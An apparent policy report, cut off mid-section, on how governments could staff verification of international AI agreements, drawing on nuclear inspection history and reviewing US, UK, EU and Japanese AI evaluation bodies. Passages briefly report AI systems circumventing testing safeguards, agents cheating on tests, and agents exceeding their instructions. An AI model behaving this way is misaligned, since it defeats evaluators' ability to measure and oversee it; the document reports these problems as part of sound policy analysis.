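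Retired experts cost less, and many are willing to help. The Energy Department has let some of its federal employees work part-time at the end of their careers while mentoring others. Several laboratories invite retired staff back as guest scientists, and one survey respondent suggested paying them little or nothing. The workshop advised against letting unpaid work become the norm. It also warned against using retirees as a stopgap, because repeatedly calling back the same expert only postpones the loss of their expertise.

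Haddal and colleagues give no figures on whether any of these practices kept people or skills. Their closest evidence is a survey score from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American civil nuclear plants. The commission began a formal programme in 2006, with a senior official in charge and a list of the knowledge it most feared losing. In a 2016 government survey, its employees gave it 73 for leadership and knowledge management, compared with an average of 59. NASA, which has a similar programme, also scored 73. These scores reflect employees' opinions of their agency, and both agencies had long done well, so the programmes may not be the reason. A more convincing test would compare how well a team measures known samples before and after its senior members retire.

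### Exercises without a treaty

Verifiers can also practise for agreements that do not exist yet. The American missile inspectorate held mock inspections before its treaties took effect, but it already knew what they would require. Nobody has yet agreed on how to verify that a nuclear warhead has been dismantled, so exercises for this have to develop the method and train people at the same time.

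Warhead dismantlement is difficult to verify because inspectors need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. A detector's full readings could reveal secrets about the design. Showing only a red or green light protects those secrets, but the inspectors then have to trust a machine that the host may have built or handled. They also have to make sure that nobody swaps the object as it moves through rooms they cannot enter.

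The United States and Britain rehearsed this kind of inspection in 2010 and 2011, and confidence between the two teams broke down even though they were close allies. Inspectors from a rival state would start with far less goodwill. Written procedures can specify which seal to check and when, but inspectors probably need practice to learn how to raise a suspicion with their hosts and settle it without ending the inspection. It is also much less damaging to discover such a problem in an exercise, when no government's compliance is in question.

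A larger group has since taken up the work. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private organisation in Washington, founded the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in 2014. More than 25 countries have taken part. The partnership includes states without nuclear weapons, whose experts would otherwise have little chance to work on the problem. In 2019 France and Germany held an exercise at a German research centre in which an international team monitored the dismantlement of an imaginary warhead.

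Such exercises keep a few people in practice and show them where a procedure fails. They can't provide many full-time jobs, so participants still need an employer to pay them between exercises.

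## What skills would verifying an AI agreement require?

No agreement yet specifies what AI verifiers would check, so governments would have to prepare them in advance, much as they have rehearsed warhead dismantlement without a treaty that requires it. Researchers have proposed verification methods, however, and each would require certain kinds of staff. Field inspectors, interviewers and intelligence analysts could start soon, but chip engineers and specialists in training large models would first have to develop most of their tools.

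### AI agreements in late 2026

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results but does not say who would verify what. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do, build ways to shut them down, and support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also plan a common framework for evaluating models. The text gives nobody a right to inspect anything. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the document lacks enforcement power.

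The list of governments has grown since the signing. The first list, in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), had six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list had nine governments and nine companies, and French President Emmanuel Macron later put the number of heads of state and government at 18. Neither the United States nor China was on either list.

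Two weeks after the signing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wants countries to develop it within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December. The day after his request, he told the Security Council that countries should also agree on common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

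Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries had already proposed exploring a permanent international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Their September statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. The United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*).

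The September summit between the leaders of the United States and China produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), and the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

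No AI agreement in force appears to let one state check another's compliance. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but it relies on them to report on their own measures. So a government that wants to hire verifiers now has to guess what a treaty will contain. If it waits for a treaty before hiring, as the United States did with seismology, it will negotiate without the experts it needs.

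### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the simplest proposal, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the AI chips and set up cameras to make sure that none are removed. States could begin this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

Verifying an AI agreement would resemble the American missile inspections of 1988, when teams compared large objects with a list. A team would need people who speak the host's language and technicians who have worked in data centres, can recognise different chips and know where a spare rack of them might be. It would also need someone who understands power supply and cooling, because a building that draws far more electricity than its declared chips need should be inspected further.

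Inspectors can count only the chips they can find. Scher and Thiergart would look for the rest by tracing chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make advanced chips and partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites. Supply-chain analysts would need to compare factory output with sales, customs records and declarations very accurately. If factories had made two million chips and the analysts could not account for 1% of them, the missing 20,000 could be enough for a large training run. Satellite analysts could help, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to other methods.

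Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes $t$ seconds means that the chip is at most

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

away, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. But each chip signs its replies with a secret number, and a state that extracted this number could have another device answer from the declared site. The method therefore needs chip designers, cryptographers and engineers who write firmware, the software built into a device. It also needs people whose job is to attack the design before a hostile government does.

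### Checking what the chips do

Counting a state's chips shows how much computing power it has but not how it uses them. In September, Guterres warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated and unverifiable (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). To verify a pause, someone has to establish that thousands of working chips are not training a new model.

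Scher and Thiergart suggest a kind of bookkeeping called compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips have done, and verifiers check as much of the record as they can. If a site has $N$ chips, the period lasts $H$ hours and the verifiers confirm $V$ chip-hours of permitted work, the unexplained remainder is

$$U = NH - V.$$

The site passes if $U$ is too small for a violation. For example, a hypothetical site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If verifiers confirm 95% of them, the other 5% equals 500 chips running the whole time, which may be harmless. But across 50 such sites, the unconfirmed chip-hours would equal 25,000 chips running the whole time, more than any one site has. Since developers can link data centres, an analyst would have to look at all the sites together.

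To confirm the record, verifiers could rerun small parts of a declared job and see whether they get the same result. They could also attach sensors to measure power use, or network taps to copy the data passing between chips, and look for anything that does not fit the declaration. Power engineers and network engineers would install and maintain this equipment. Security specialists from both sides would have to vet it, because the host would worry about spying and the inspectors about tampering. The reruns would need a small computing centre that both sides trusted, with its own guards and technicians.

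Analysts of training workloads would probably be the scarcest specialists. An operator might declare that a job kept all its chips busy for 30 days when a good team could have finished it in 20. A third of the chip-hours might then have gone to something else. Only someone with experience training large models is likely to know whether the operator was cheating or just inefficient. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among unsolved research problems. The CORRTEX measurements of nuclear tests also depended on experience of similar events.

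An easier option is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe, for example, a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's text but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access and enough networking knowledge to find a hidden cable, but they would not have to see anyone's code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

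A draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would require still more expertise. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and ban research leading towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Chip tracking would help enforce the training limit. Enforcing the research ban would require people who could read technical work and decide whether, for example, a more efficient training method broke the rules. The people best able to judge would often be those who had done such research before the ban.

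### Testing the right model

Some agreements might depend on what a model can do. Model evaluators would then test it, with help from specialists in subjects such as biology or cyberattacks. Governments already employ some evaluators, but a rival could give them a weaker model than the one it uses, which is seldom a problem with a friendly company.

Scher and Thiergart propose using a protected area of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Evaluators could use it to confirm that the model they are testing has the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as the one in service, without being able to copy them. Simple versions of this technology exist, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. Security engineers would therefore have to improve the chips before anyone could put much trust in the evaluators' results.

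The evaluators would also have to judge whether the tests themselves are reliable. Scher and Thiergart call the science of evaluation immature. The leaders who signed the September statement noted that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards. Scher and Thiergart hope that a mutually trusted AI system might one day do the testing and reveal only the result. This could save a lot of work, but each government would still need experts to decide whether to trust that system.

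### People as sources

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, group the options into six layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features in chips, network taps, and analogue sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but they also think states will probably be able to get round the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

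The other layers of verification need little new technology. Interviewers would need to speak the language and understand the work well enough to notice when two engineers' accounts of a training run conflict. A whistleblower programme would need lawyers and people who can protect informants from their own governments. Nobody knows how well these methods would work against a state that gave the forbidden project to a few loyal people.

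Using several layers helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each had a 30% chance of exposing a given violation, a figure chosen only for illustration. Three independent layers would then expose it with a probability of

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%,$$

and six would raise this to about 88%. But the layers would not be fully independent, because the small, loyal team that produced no whistleblowers would probably also lie well in interviews.

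| Method | Main specialists | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Inspectors with languages, data-centre technicians | Yes, with the host's permission |
| Tracing chips and looking for hidden sites | Supply-chain and satellite analysts, other intelligence staff | Yes, but its reliability is uncertain |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Interviewers, linguists, lawyers | Yes, but their reliability is uncertain |
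| Limiting links between chips | Network engineers, inspectors | Probably soon |
| Security features in chips | Chip designers, firmware engineers, cryptographers | Partly; current versions may not resist a state |
| Network taps, power sensors and reruns | Network and power engineers, workload analysts, security specialists | No; research comes first |
| Testing another state's model | Model evaluators, subject specialists, security engineers | Partly; confirming that it is the right model needs research |

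Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research, though they estimated that one device, which would sit beside a chip and check its work, would take less than two years to design and test. A government that wants such methods should therefore hire researchers well before operators. In the meantime, its first inspectors could do a simpler version of the job, since Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace missing technology. American inspectors at Votkinsk similarly used tape measures, although checking what a chip is computing would require other tools.

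### A staffing example

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose an agreement covers 50 data centres and a team of six visits each one four times a year. That makes 1,200 person-visits. If an inspector can make 12 visits a year, the inspectorate needs

$$\frac{50 \times 4 \times 6}{12} = 100$$

field inspectors. Twelve visits is a plausible load, since Tamara McKenna, the Coast Guard linguist, made about 17 a year under the missile treaty. By the usual tenure formula, the inspectorate would need about 33 recruits a year if people stayed for three years and about 14 if they stayed for seven.

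These 100 people do not include analysts or researchers. If the work from each of the 200 visits took one analyst a month, the inspectorate would need about 17 workload analysts. They would be a small part of the payroll but possibly the hardest people to hire.

The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as above. The recruitment figures assume a three-year stay, except in the last row.

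| Assumption | Range | Field inspectors | Recruits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 20 to 500 | 40 to 1,000 | 13 to 333 |
| Visits to each site a year | 2 to 12 | 50 to 300 | 17 to 100 |
| Team size | 4 to 10 | 67 to 167 | 22 to 56 |
| Visits per inspector a year | 20 down to 8 | 60 to 150 | 20 to 50 |
| Length of stay | 7 years down to 3 | 100 | 14 to 33 |

Doubling the number of sites, visits or people per team has the same effect on the size of the inspectorate, so the most important assumption is probably the number of sites, which has the widest plausible range. An agreement on the largest data centres might cover a few dozen. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so verifiers might have to watch even fairly small centres. Lowering the size threshold could easily make the inspectorate ten times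 larger, while keeping inspectors in their jobs longer only roughly halves recruitment. The test-ban experts of 1958 faced a similar choice when they decided how small an explosion their network had to identify.

Reliable cameras and sensors might replace three of the four annual visits and cut the field staff to 25. But governments would first have to pay engineers to make this equipment reliable.

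### How far the nuclear comparison holds

AI chips are physical objects, like nuclear material, so much of the experience recruiting and training nuclear inspectors should apply to the people who count chips. It applies less well to people who study AI models.

The US government owned the laboratories that trained nuclear inspectors, but private companies own most of the leading AI models and employ many of the people who know how to train them. The Paris Call reflects this, because companies signed it alongside governments and promised to support outside evaluation only in ways consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A government could buy its own chips and train staff on openly available models, but it would have trouble learning what a normal frontier training run looks like without the companies' help. Former company staff might also have to inspect their old colleagues.

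Knowledge of AI also goes out of date much faster than nuclear knowledge. Plutonium-240 splits at the same rate as it did when Howard Menlove joined the Los Alamos safeguards programme in 1967, so much of what he learned then is still true. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given AI capability every year, a limit on training compute would have to fall to an eighth of its original level after three years to block the same capability. The limit, the chips and the typical training method might all change in the time a nuclear inspector takes to become experienced. Some skills would last longer, such as dealing with an obstructive host or noticing that a record is too tidy.

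A third problem is what to measure. Inspectors can measure plutonium very precisely. Chips and electricity are just as measurable, but they are only rough guides to what a model can do, and no unit of dangerous capability exists. Baker and colleagues admit that verifiers could prove a model met a technical limit without showing that the limit made anyone safer. The Americans and Soviets faced a milder version of this problem when they argued for years over how to convert seismic readings into kilotons. They could settle the matter by setting off an explosion of known size, but AI evaluators have no equivalent test.

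Models are also easy to copy. Safeguards accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because less remains in the store, but it wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, since the original stays in place. Scher and Thiergart would try to keep the weights inside closely watched data centres, which makes computer security part of the verifier's job.

### Is AI unsuitable for arms control?

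These differences support the pessimistic view that arms-control verification works for missiles and reactors but not for software. An operator can change a program minutes after the inspectors leave. Hospitals, shops and armies use the same chips, so a violation may look like ordinary business from outside. If training becomes cheap enough, a state could break the agreement using uncounted chips, and a large inspectorate would then give false assurance. The ban on biological weapons has similar problems and only weak verification.

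Baker and colleagues reply that they would monitor only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which are hard to run without much hardware, electricity and staff. An operator who switches programs after a visit would still have to explain the missing chip-hours at the next one. They add that extreme shared dangers have led rivals to cooperate before, for example after the Cuban missile crisis. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, but they assume that governments have a strong political commitment to the agreement, and the declarations of 2026 do not yet show such a commitment.

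The reply works fairly well for limits on very large training runs, at least while the most dangerous models need them. It helps little with rules about how people use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said President Trump and China's President Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A chip inspector could not check compliance, because the same computer could run with or without an officer's approval. Verifiers would need people who understand military command systems, and both militaries would have to let them examine how those systems work.

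## How well are government AI evaluation bodies staffed?

Governments already employ model evaluators, one type of specialist an AI agreement might need. Britain's AI Security Institute has the strongest known team. The US centre at the Commerce Department has about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and three people led it between April and July 2026. The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. None of these bodies was designed to test a model that a rival government was trying to hide.

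### The US centre since 2023

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Under President Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office, and later joined the AI company Anthropic. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute that June as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The think tank IFP, which estimated the cost of the centre's work in spring 2026, says the centre's new mandate focused more on national security and foreign AI.

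The centre's leadership became unstable in 2026. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became the centre's acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in early November.

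By October the centre also had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The changes of leader probably matter more than the new name, because the centre tests American models under voluntary agreements, and a company has to trust whoever will handle its unreleased model. ABC News also reports departures from the centre but does not say how many, so it is hard to tell whether the technical team has been as unstable as the leadership.

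### The halt in publishing

On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified way of measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre. In a letter to two White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd cited reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier (the most advanced) models (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible, because open findings help other researchers.

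The halt was only partial. In July the centre published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the second jointly with Britain. It later published one of GLM-5.3, which came out in August. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that exceed their instructions (see NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026)). It is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks.

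All three of these model assessments covered Chinese models, so the order seems to have mainly stopped reports on American ones. Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed account of what a model can break into might help an attacker. But if the government publishes only a rival's weaknesses, foreign readers will have trouble trusting even the accurate reports. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to catch mistakes, as happened when the US government withheld data on Soviet nuclear tests.

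### Reporting to the White House

*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026), citing the news website The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Budd addressed his letter to the same two men. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

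Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

Both readings are plausible, and they could both be right. The old Arms Control and Disarmament Agency shows that a separate office can keep its independence for years and still lose influence. An evaluator with good results and no access to the president might have little effect on policy. So far, however, there is more evidence of drawbacks than of benefits. The order to stop publishing came within about two months of the invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross, and in November the centre's allocation was still $10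 million a year. A better test will come when the centre finds a serious problem in an American model that the White House wants to promote.

### What $10 million buys

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. IFP puts the working budget at about $15 million, because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It assumes that a technical employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and costs about $350,000 a year once overheads are included. A budget of $B$ dollars could then pay for at most

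$$N = \frac{B}{350{,}000}$$

technical staff, if the centre spent it on nothing else.

| Figure | Amount a year | Most technical staff it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation from Congress, 2026 | $10 million | 29 |
| The same, with half of the loan | $15 million | 43 |
| Amount in the House bill, 2027–2032 | $20 million | 57 |
| President's budget request, 2027 | $27 million | 77 |
| IFP's estimate of the full need | $84 million | 240 |
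| Withdrawn amendment to the House bill | $100 million | 286 |

Actual staff numbers would be lower because evaluators also need computing power, contractors and support staff. In IFP's full plan, the four main areas of work would cost about $52 million, which would pay for roughly 150 technical people. IFP is arguing for a bigger centre, but even its minimal version, which would run basic tests and do little with foreign partners, would cost $26 million. With $10 million, fewer than 30 people would have to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models and technical standards.

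Evaluation bodies have ways to get people besides money. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers. IFP suggests borrowing staff from other agencies, but considers such loans too piecemeal to run even a minimal centre.

### The bill to make the centre permanent

On 25 June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A commerce secretary can currently rename or reorganise the centre without asking Congress, as Lutnick did in 2025. The bill would also rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

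The bill authorises $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the higher sum (FedScoop). Kratsios has told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

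After the committee's vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. A separate Senate bill would create a similar centre and extend NIST's power to hire technical experts until 2035, according to an unofficial summary by congress.wiki (2026). Both parties seem to want a larger centre, so the delay comes more from settling its size and duties than from open opposition.

### How Britain recruited

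Britain also started with almost nobody. Its science department had one AI researcher when the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead the work. About a year later, UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. By 2025, according to its website, it had more than 100 and funding of £66 million a year. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but has remained part of the same department.

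Several senior recruits came from companies and universities that already did this research: Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, from OpenAI; Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind; and Yarin Gal from the University of Oxford. People like these can judge other candidates, and they probably made the institute more attractive to younger researchers. The chance to test powerful models before release must have helped too, since few employers outside the AI companies could offer it.

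The institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, combining a normal civil service salary with an allowance for technical skills. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has attracted top people despite paying less than private companies. At October 2026 exchange rates, £145,000 is about $195,000, almost exactly the salary that IFP assumes for an average technical employee at the US centre. Competing for staff is more expensive in San Francisco than in London, but the comparison suggests that exceptionally high pay was not the reason for Britain's success.

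Less is known about who has left. Leung stayed in government when she changed roles in September 2026, becoming the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (see Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). That is a much smaller loss than if she had left for a company, although she now has two jobs. Without a yearly count of how many people leave and where they go, outsiders can't tell whether the institute keeps its evaluators long enough for them to become experienced.

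In October 2026, the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years' funding at the 2025 rate, so the effect on hiring will depend on how quickly the institute can spend it. The government also announced £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory, which may need some of the same specialists.

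### Brussels and Tokyo

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Unlike the British and American bodies, it enforces a law, the 2024 AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe, and evaluate the models itself if the documents are not enough. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

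The European Commission said in May 2024 that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff. That total includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so it overstates how many people can test a model. The office's early advertisements for technology specialists offered a type of contract that EU rules generally limit to six years. The OPCW has a seven-year limit, so the office could face similar turnover.

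Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within a public agency that promotes information technology. The institute advises companies but cannot compel them to provide their models. One of its guidance documents recommends planning for AI incidents on the assumption that some are inevitable. The institute wants operators to be able to see what an AI system is doing and contain it, because otherwise a single failure might force them to shut down far more than necessary. Writing such advice takes expertise, but it gives staff less practice in finding out what a particular model can do.

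### A chemistry test from start to finish

The DualChem test shows how an evaluation works and who contributes what. The company Scale AI built it with the US centre and published it in October 2026. It measures how well AI models answer chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and whether they recognise the danger. The account below draws on FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

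Government officials first chose the subject, picking chemistry when Scale asked which national security risk to start with. Making this choice requires people who know which threats matter and which questions existing tests leave out. Earlier chemistry tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse without understanding much.

Experts then wrote 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making substances. A question might ask for a procedure that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one. Evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed the questions. A wrong answer key can ruin the result by making a model appear less knowledgeable than it is.

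Scale kept the test questions private. Models learn from published material, so a model that has seen the questions may score well without having the skill being tested. But because the questions are private, the government has to trust the people who hold them, and outsiders cannot fully check how good the questions are.

The team next **ran about 30 frontier models** and compared their answers with the experts' judgements. The models got about half the questions right, and the best ones about 67%. If $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ the number of questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about

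$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{600}} \approx 0.038,$$

or nearly four percentage points either way. The gap between the best models and the average is therefore probably real, but a gap of one or two points between two models could easily be chance. The formula also treats the questions as a random sample of chemistry problems, which they are not, since experts chose them. A statistician has to decide how much that matters.

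Most surprisingly, models often recognised that a question might be dangerous and answered it anyway. The researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Finally, someone has to **decide what the scores mean**. A model that answers 67% of the questions correctly may still help a beginner make a chemical weapon little more than a textbook would. Measuring that help would require a different experiment, such as comparing how well beginners do with and without the model. Scale accepts that the government must interpret the results and decide on policy, though it also hopes to build many more such tests for it. A centre that bought all its tests would still need enough chemists and statisticians to know when a supplier was wrong.

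### Getting the best out of a model

Testing an AI agent that uses tools and works for hours is harder than marking a model's answers to questions, as in DualChem. IFP says staff have to try different arrangements of tools and instructions to find the most a model can do. They also read hundreds of pages of its working to see whether it solved a task properly, guessed until something worked, or failed because the task was faulty. Agents sometimes cheat on tests, a problem the US centre has written about. An inexperienced evaluator could therefore make a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

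Skilled staff can learn a lot about a model without the company's help if it is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US centre, CAISI, had finished a 21-page report on it by 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at cyberattack as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That put it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber skills.

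The report puts models on a common scale, on which 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model scores $D$ points more than another, its odds are higher by a factor of

$$10^{D/400}.$$

For example, if a model solves half of a set of tasks, its odds are one to one. A model 400 points higher would have odds of ten to one and solve about 91% of them. The scale lets analysts track progress over time, although its meaning depends on which tasks they include.

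The centre also found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards (NIST, 2026). UK AISI reached a similar view of GLM-5.2's cyber skills, finding that it and another Chinese model performed as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This agreement is reassuring because each institute had to decide for itself how to test the model, though they share some software and work together.

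### Dependence on the companies

Evaluators cannot download closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. After a model's release, they can test it through the same paid service as other customers, but testing it earlier requires the company's permission. They may also need a version without the usual safeguards, because when a model refuses a request, they cannot tell whether it could have answered.

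The British institute has no legal power to demand any of this, but its cooperation with companies has worked well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and the UK government says companies use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. In September 2026, however, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but the episode showed that it depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies.

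American agencies also struggle to get access to AI models. IFP reports that CISA, which helps protect the country's power grids and other critical systems, still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release. The US centre works through voluntary agreements and leads only unclassified tests, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In September Trump asked companies to sign a voluntary safety pact that relies on "tremendous self-policing", but the administration has not explained how it will check compliance.

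### Which of these bodies could verify an agreement?

The table compares how useful the four bodies would be if states agreed to limit what their models could do.

| Body | How it gets closed models before release | What it could offer a verifier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Voluntary agreements | Experience of assessing Chinese models, contact with intelligence agencies | Very small budget, no permanent head |
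| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary cooperation | A large technical team and widely used testing software | The United States can interrupt its access |
| EU AI Office | Cooperation, backed by legal powers over models for the EU market | Authority to demand documents and test models | Its law does not cover military AI |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Voluntary cooperation | Advice on testing and incidents | No power to demand models |

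The British institute is the closest to being ready. Several other national institutes, including the US centre, already use its testing software, Inspect, which would make it easier for two governments to repeat each other's tests. The British institute and the US centre also tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Joint testing would be useful practice for an agreement, but two allies testing a third country's model have little reason to hide anything from each other. By contrast, American and British teams lost confidence in one another during their warhead exercise, when one side had secrets to protect.

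The EU's powers would be weaker for verifying an agreement between states, because they depend on companies wanting to sell in Europe. China or the United States could keep a model for its own military and never offer it there, and that might be the model an agreement most needed to cover. The law would be more useful for checking whether companies that sell in Europe complied with commitments their governments had made.

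The US centre has the best reason to learn how to assess a rival's models, and already does so. But a March presentation by NIST (2026) lists the centre's aims as spreading American AI at home and abroad, tracking the competition with China, and protecting American systems. Its official duties also include guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. A national verifier does not have to be neutral. The Air Force centre that monitors foreign nuclear tests, for example, works only for the United States. Even so, a body that promotes an industry is in a weaker position when it has to tell its own government that the industry has broken an agreement. The nuclear weapons laboratories had a similar conflict when they advised on a test ban.

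Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. They want the institute to consider research on verification, in partnership with the government agency that funds high-risk science. China might not regard a close American ally as neutral, especially one that tests Chinese models with the United States, so the research looks more promising than acting as a broker. The research would need engineers who understand chips and data centres, but the institute has mostly hired people to test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

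## Who should employ AI verifiers, and on what terms?

The United States already employs officials who check where American AI chips end up, but they work for an export-control bureau that lost about a fifth of its staff between 2024 and early 2026. The national laboratories seem better suited to employ the engineers who would design verification tools. A separate agency could inspect data centres once an agreement is in place. Most of these employers would have to compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more.

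### The export-control bureau

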